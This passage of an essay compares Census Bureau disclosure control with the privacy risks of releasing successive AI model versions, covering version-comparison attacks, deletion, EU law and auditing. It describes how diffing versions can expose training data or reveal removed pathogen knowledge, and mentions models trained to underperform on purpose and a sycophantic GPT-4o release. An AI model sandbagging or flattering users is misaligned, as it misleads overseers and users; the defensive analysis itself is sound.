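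For the 2030 census, the bureau plans to publish a demonstration file in mid-2027 and use the public's comments in decisions in 2028. Abowd told NPR that the redistricting data would need a complete redesign and that coarsening would drastically reduce its detail. Asked whether some mapmakers might find the result unusable, he replied, "I'm pretty sure most would." He is defending a system he built, but his claim is sound, because a mapmaker cannot draw districts of equal population from block counts given as ranges. A new administration could revoke the order before 2030, but the bureau would then have lost several years of preparation for a different method.

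### Who decides how much privacy to give up

Hawes told the Boston audience that the balance between accuracy and confidentiality is "inherently a policy decision". Hart likewise argues that the bureau presented its choice of ε for the 2020 system as a technical matter, although it was a judgement about how much risk to accept. The order's supporters have a good case here, because no theorem can determine how much error in the counts is acceptable to protect one person's confidentiality, and elected governments are entitled to put accuracy first.

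But the order prescribes methods as well as setting that priority, and banning a method can make the statistics worse for the same level of confidentiality. The government could have asked for more accuracy by raising ε, as the bureau did in 2021 after users complained. It could even have set ε so high that the noise hardly mattered, and accepted the risk openly. Under the order, the bureau still has to decide how much risk to accept, but it no longer has a single number to express that decision. Hart lists the method that will replace formal privacy accounting among the unanswered questions.

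The public could also take part more in the 2020 decision than in the 2026 one. Users had almost two years to examine demonstration files before the bureau fixed the 2020 settings, and their objections changed the result. The first demonstration file for the 2026 rule will come about a year after the rule itself.

Respondents had little say in either case. The law requires them to answer and the bureau to keep their answers confidential, but it does not specify how. When households filled in the American Community Survey in 2025, the bureau still protected its results with noise. By the time it published the results for that year, the department had banned the use of noise in new statistics.

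## What the evidence implies for releasing new versions

The 2010, 2020 and 2030 censuses will have used three different approaches to disclosure control, but much of what the Census Bureau learned doesn't depend on the method. In *Towards a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance*, Hawes, Brassell and colleagues (2025) list seven things a good system should do, such as track cumulative risk and be open to inspection. They wrote mainly for statistical agencies, but they note that the principles could apply to any organisation that has to protect confidential data. Several of the principles suit AI developers.

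### Census lessons that carry over

A developer should assess all its releases together, because versions that seem safe individually may not be safe in combination. To do this, it can keep a register of every release that records which data went into it, who could use it, whether those users saw text, logits or weights, and what protection it had. The review of the next version would start from that register.

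The review should also assume the attacker has every earlier version. If a version only returned text and its weights never leaked, the developer can assume the attacker saved its text outputs but not its logits.

The bureau learned how much its 2010 tables exposed only after it had published them. But before it approved the final settings for the 2020 demographic tables in October 2022, it ran the new system on the 2010 responses and repeated its attack. Abowd and colleagues report that among the most exposed people the attack could link to a record, it inferred race and ethnicity correctly for 22%, compared with 95% using the original tables. Guessing in proportion to the race and ethnicity of each block's residents is right for about 20%.

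A developer can run a stricter test than any outsider because it has the update set. It can plant canaries, score every real record, and look for the people most exposed by comparing versions. An average success rate would hide them, just as the national totals from the census attack hid the people on whom it nearly always succeeded. Abowd and colleagues liken the bureau's periodic checks to penetration tests of computer systems. Developers would have to repeat their tests too, since a low success rate shows only that one kind of attack fails for now.

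Publishing the method lets other people check it, which the bureau's secrecy about swapping prevented. The bureau plans to be more open for 2030. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that the 2027 demonstration files will include simulated responses, so that researchers can compare protected tables with unprotected data. A developer could similarly invent a set of customer chats, train two versions of a model on them with its real procedure, and publish the chats along with the models for anyone to attack. This might reveal a flaw in the procedure before it was used on real people's data, though it wouldn't prove that the real versions are safe.

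Hawes and colleagues also separate the choice of a method from the choice of how strictly to apply it. The Census Bureau did this in its original plan for 2030. It explained that it had chosen differential privacy for block population counts but had not decided how accurate the counts should be, and that it wanted users to try demonstration files first. A developer could likewise consult the people affected and decide before training how much quality to give up for privacy. Hawes and colleagues count the people who supplied the data among those affected. A developer could easily overlook them, because they seldom know they are in the training data and so are less likely to complain than customers are when a model gets worse.

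### Where the comparison fails

A census record describes one person, and the bureau has a workable idea of what exposes it, namely an inference that depends on that person's own response. It is less clear how certain an inference must be to count as a disclosure. Hawes and colleagues consider 99%, 95% and 50%, and conclude that there is typically no objective answer.

Developers have not agreed on what a privacy guarantee should protect. In a collection of customer chats, it could be a message, a conversation, everything one customer wrote, or a business plan that several customers mention. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which corresponds to none of these. Two developers could both truthfully report an ε of 2 while protecting very different things. The census framework fits safety changes even less well, because a safety change is a general fact about the model,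 and disclosure control is designed to let people learn general facts.

The bureau also controls every table it makes from its responses, so it can try to add up the risk. A developer who publishes weights can't do this. A hospital might fine-tune the model on patient records and share the result, which creates a pair of versions that the developer didn't plan and doesn't know about. The hospital is responsible for testing that pair. If the developer later deletes someone's data from its own model, the hospital's version is still derived from the one that contained it.

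Unlike a published table, a model's weights let people run queries they think of later, including those needed for a new attack. A version that was safe when it was released may therefore become less safe even if nobody changes it.

No statute comparable to the census law covers the release of AI models. Privacy law applies if a model contains personal data, but it does not address what a safety update reveals.

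### What the law requires

The closest European equivalent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 17 gives people the right, with some exceptions, to have their personal data erased without undue delay. An organisation that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing it about the erasure request. This duty is fairly clear for a customer database, but for a model it depends on whether the weights contain personal data.

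In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, rejected the view that a trained model is always anonymous. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant for every person in the training data.

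The board tells regulators to consider any additional information an attacker may have, and to expect different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can use. Its examples of attacks to test include membership inference and reconstruction, but not comparing versions. An earlier version that anyone can download is surely additional information, so a developer that tested the new version in isolation would struggle to defend a claim of anonymity. A developer that can't document its measures may also breach the GDPR's accountability rules.

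The board's newer guidance is still a draft. EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) came out in July, and the law firm SKW Schwarz notes that the consultation ran until October 30. Three points in the draft matter for model versions:

- Anonymous data can become personal again as attacks improve and more information becomes available, and the organisation is then accountable for any further processing. A new version could have this effect on an old one at a stroke, as in the linear regressions that revealed almost nothing about a person until the developer deleted that person's record.
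- A ban in a contract does not count as a legal prohibition. A licence that forbids users to compare versions would therefore be a weak defence by itself.
- The board cites a court case about a press release, in which the judges asked what an investigative journalist could work out. By the same reasoning, a developer who publishes weights should ask what a skilled researcher could recover.

The European Commission had proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, and with it the scope of these rules, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU law. In February, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged legislators to reject the change (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *EU drops revised GDPR personal data definition amid regulatory pressure*, national governments have removed it from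 their text. SKW Schwarz described the package's GDPR provisions as still under discussion when the draft guidelines appeared.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and publish a summary of their training data. Most open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement but still need the summary. The act set August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing these rules. Under the voluntary code of practice of July 2025, developers update the documentation for each new version, keep earlier documentation for ten years, and record which model a fine-tune came from. These records would provide much of the register needed to review cumulative risk, though regulators and business customers see more of them than the public does. The code has no specific provision for checking what a comparison of two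 versions would leak.

Developers' policies mostly aim to maintain continuity for customers. Anthropic's 60 days of notice and OpenAI's six months give customers time to move to a new model, but also keep the old and new versions running side by side. If the old version contains the data of someone who has asked for erasure, a long notice period could conflict with the duty to erase it without undue delay.

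### Comparing the options

The strongest case is for testing each new version against all earlier public ones, because this produces evidence about the actual release. The work is manageable, since a tenth version requires nine comparisons and a test of the whole series. However, testing covers only known attacks and can't include derivatives the developer doesn't know about. It also protects people only if the developer is willing to delay or change a release that fails.

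Limiting access to logits takes little effort and is easy to reverse. It blocks the methods that recover text from full logits, and users of many products would not notice. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues suggest that a developer could enforce the limit on a user's own device by running the model in a protected part of the processor. But the limit has no effect once the weights are public. The EDPB similarly says in its opinion that controls on a model's output may make queries less revealing without affecting what someone with direct access can extract. The limit also deprives customers and outside auditors of a useful tool, and comparing two versions that return only text can still reveal a change in behaviour.

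Retiring an old hosted version stops new queries to it. This is most valuable after a deletion, because the old version still contains the deleted data. Retirement does not affect answers that users have already saved. It also forces customers who built a product on the old version to adapt sooner, and researchers can no longer use that version to check earlier findings.

A developer that never meant to publish intermediate checkpoints loses nothing by withholding them. Withholding them helped to hide a canary in the 2020 experiments, but it does not justify claiming a smaller privacy loss. People who study how behaviour develops during training need those checkpoints. Withholding them makes most sense when the final stage of training used private data.

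Grouping deletions with other changes reduces the number of releases. In classifiers, this helped somewhat to hide deleted records, but in language models, unrelated text did little to hide deleted passages. Waiting for a larger batch also keeps people's data in use for longer. It is reasonable for developers to process deletions as part of a regular update, as long as they don't rely on this to protect the deleted data.

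Differential privacy is the only option with a formal guarantee, but it makes the model less accurate. It suits fine-tuning on private records better than training from scratch, because the public base model has already learned most of what the task requires. Adding it to a later version can't protect data that an earlier, unprotected version exposed. It also does little to hide safety changes between versions.

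Customers can use a public change log to check whether a shift in behaviour was deliberate. Auditors can use it to decide where to look, but so can attackers. Describing the kind of change without its details can reduce this problem. For example, "Updated refusals in biology" is useful to a customer, whereas a list of the organisms concerned would mainly help someone who wanted to undo the update.

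These options are hard to rank in general because each can be made more or less strict. Hawes and colleagues warn agencies against comparing a strict version of one method with a lax version of another. Similarly, a cap of five log probabilities is not comparable with a cap of twenty. Differential privacy combined with a test against the base model is probably the best choice for private data in a new fine-tune. If the model is hosted, limiting its output is also sensible.

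### Secrecy and auditing

Auditors looking for a backdoor and attackers looking for private records compare model versions in much the same way, so a developer who hides the differences between versions also makes unwanted changes harder to find.

Auditors need help identifying models that have been trained to underperform. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which an auditing team examined five models, two of which had been trained to underperform on certain tasks. The team classified only one of the five correctly.

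The argument for publishing versions openly is that nobody has to trust the developer. A company that downloads a fine-tune from a stranger can compare it with the original before using it. Outsiders have also used published weights to find things that developers had not mentioned, such as training on prompts for Midjourney. But publication is permanent and gives attackers the same access.

A developer who withholds a version can still publish it later, which is a good reason for caution if the training data was private. But customers then have to rely on the developer's own checks, which can fail. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o even though it had both versions and all the data behind them.

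Giving vetted auditors access to pairs of model versions is a compromise with a precedent in official statistics. In the United States, approved researchers can work with confidential records in Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. Jarosz and colleagues expect more researchers to need these centres as the noise ban removes detail from public tables, and they report worries about cost and bottlenecks, particularly for smaller institutions. Model audits could have the same problems, leaving access mainly to a few well-funded groups.

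The auditors would not always need the weights, because Diff Mining works from logits alone if both models divide text into the same tokens. A developer could run both versions on its own servers, let an auditor query them, and check the results for personal data before they leave those servers. The code of practice already partly provides for this, as it calls for developers of the most capable models to give independent evaluators access to a pair of versions, the released model and the corresponding one with the fewest safeguards.

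With vetted access, an auditor's employee could leak what they learn, and a contract alone will not prevent that. A developer who chooses and pays its auditors may also prefer undemanding ones. Vetted access still seems the best of the three approaches for hosted models, because it preserves most of the value of auditing while exposing the data to few people. With open weights, the developer makes most of the decision when it publishes the first version. After that, it can keep a pair of versions private only by not publishing the next one.

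### Three versions of one model

Suppose a European software company publishes the weights of version 1, which it trained on public text. It fine-tunes this model on support chats from 20,000 customers and offers the result, version 1.1, as a hosted service that returns text and a few log probabilities. Later, 300 customers ask the company to delete their data. The company also decides that the model contains too much knowledge about growing dangerous pathogens. It develops version 1.2 to remove both the customers' data and this knowledge.

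| Pair | What separates the two versions | Who can compare them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.1 | All the customer chats | Any customer, using the public weights |
| 1.1 and 1.2 | The 300 customers' chats and the pathogen knowledge | Customers who can query both or saved answers from 1.1 |
| 1 and 1.2 | The remaining chats and the pathogen knowledge | Any customer, using the public weights |

The most important privacy decisions come before version 1.1 is released. The company should remove repeated text from the chats, test the fine-tune against version 1, and turn off log probabilities unless customers need them. It should not publish the weights of 1.1 without strong protection, because after ordinary fine-tuning, someone with both sets of weights and a copy of a chat could probably confirm that the chat was in the data.

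Deletion is easier than usual here because version 1 never saw the chats. The company can fine-tune version 1 again on the chats of the remaining 19,700 customers, which achieves exact unlearning and requires only one fine-tuning run. But the training data for 1.1 and 1.2 then differs only by the deleted chats, so comparing the two models could reveal them. The company should therefore retire 1.1 as soon as 1.2 is ready instead of running both for months. Before it erases the 300 customers' chats, it should also try to recover them from the two models, because it needs the originals to check the results.

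Differential privacy would make the deletion much less delicate. Suppose the company protects everything each customer wrote and spends a ρ of 0.05 on version 1.1. With δ at one in a million, ε is about 1.7. It then trains 1.2 from version 1 with another 0.05. The remaining customers' chats go into both versions, so their total is

ε ≈ 0.1 + 2√(0.1 × 13.8) ≈ 2.5.

Setting δ aside, an attacker who starts at 50% confidence that a customer is in the data can reach at most 92% if that customer's chats went into both versions, compared with 85% after version 1.1 alone. For the 300 customers whose chats went into only one version, ε stays at 1.7, and comparing 1.1 with 1.2 cannot raise it. With only 20,000 customers, however, this much protection would require a lot of noise, and the fine-tune might no longer be worth having.

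Auditors may want the company to keep 1.1, but the weights of 1.1 may contain the deleted chats. The company could let auditors compare 1.1 with 1.2 before the launch and then destroy its copy of 1.1. Later auditors could compare 1.2 with version 1, which never contained any chats, but they could no longer separate the changes made in 1.1 from those made in 1.2.

The pathogen knowledge is a different problem, because anyone can download version 1, which still contains it. Removing it from 1.2 is worth doing, but only stops customers from getting it through the hosted service. If the company also published the weights of 1.2, a comparison with version 1 could reveal which subjects it had tried to remove. That is a reason to offer 1.2 only as a hosted service, and to say in the change log only that the company had processed deletion requests and restricted some biological knowledge. To keep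 the knowledge from everyone, the company would have had to remove it before publishing version 1.
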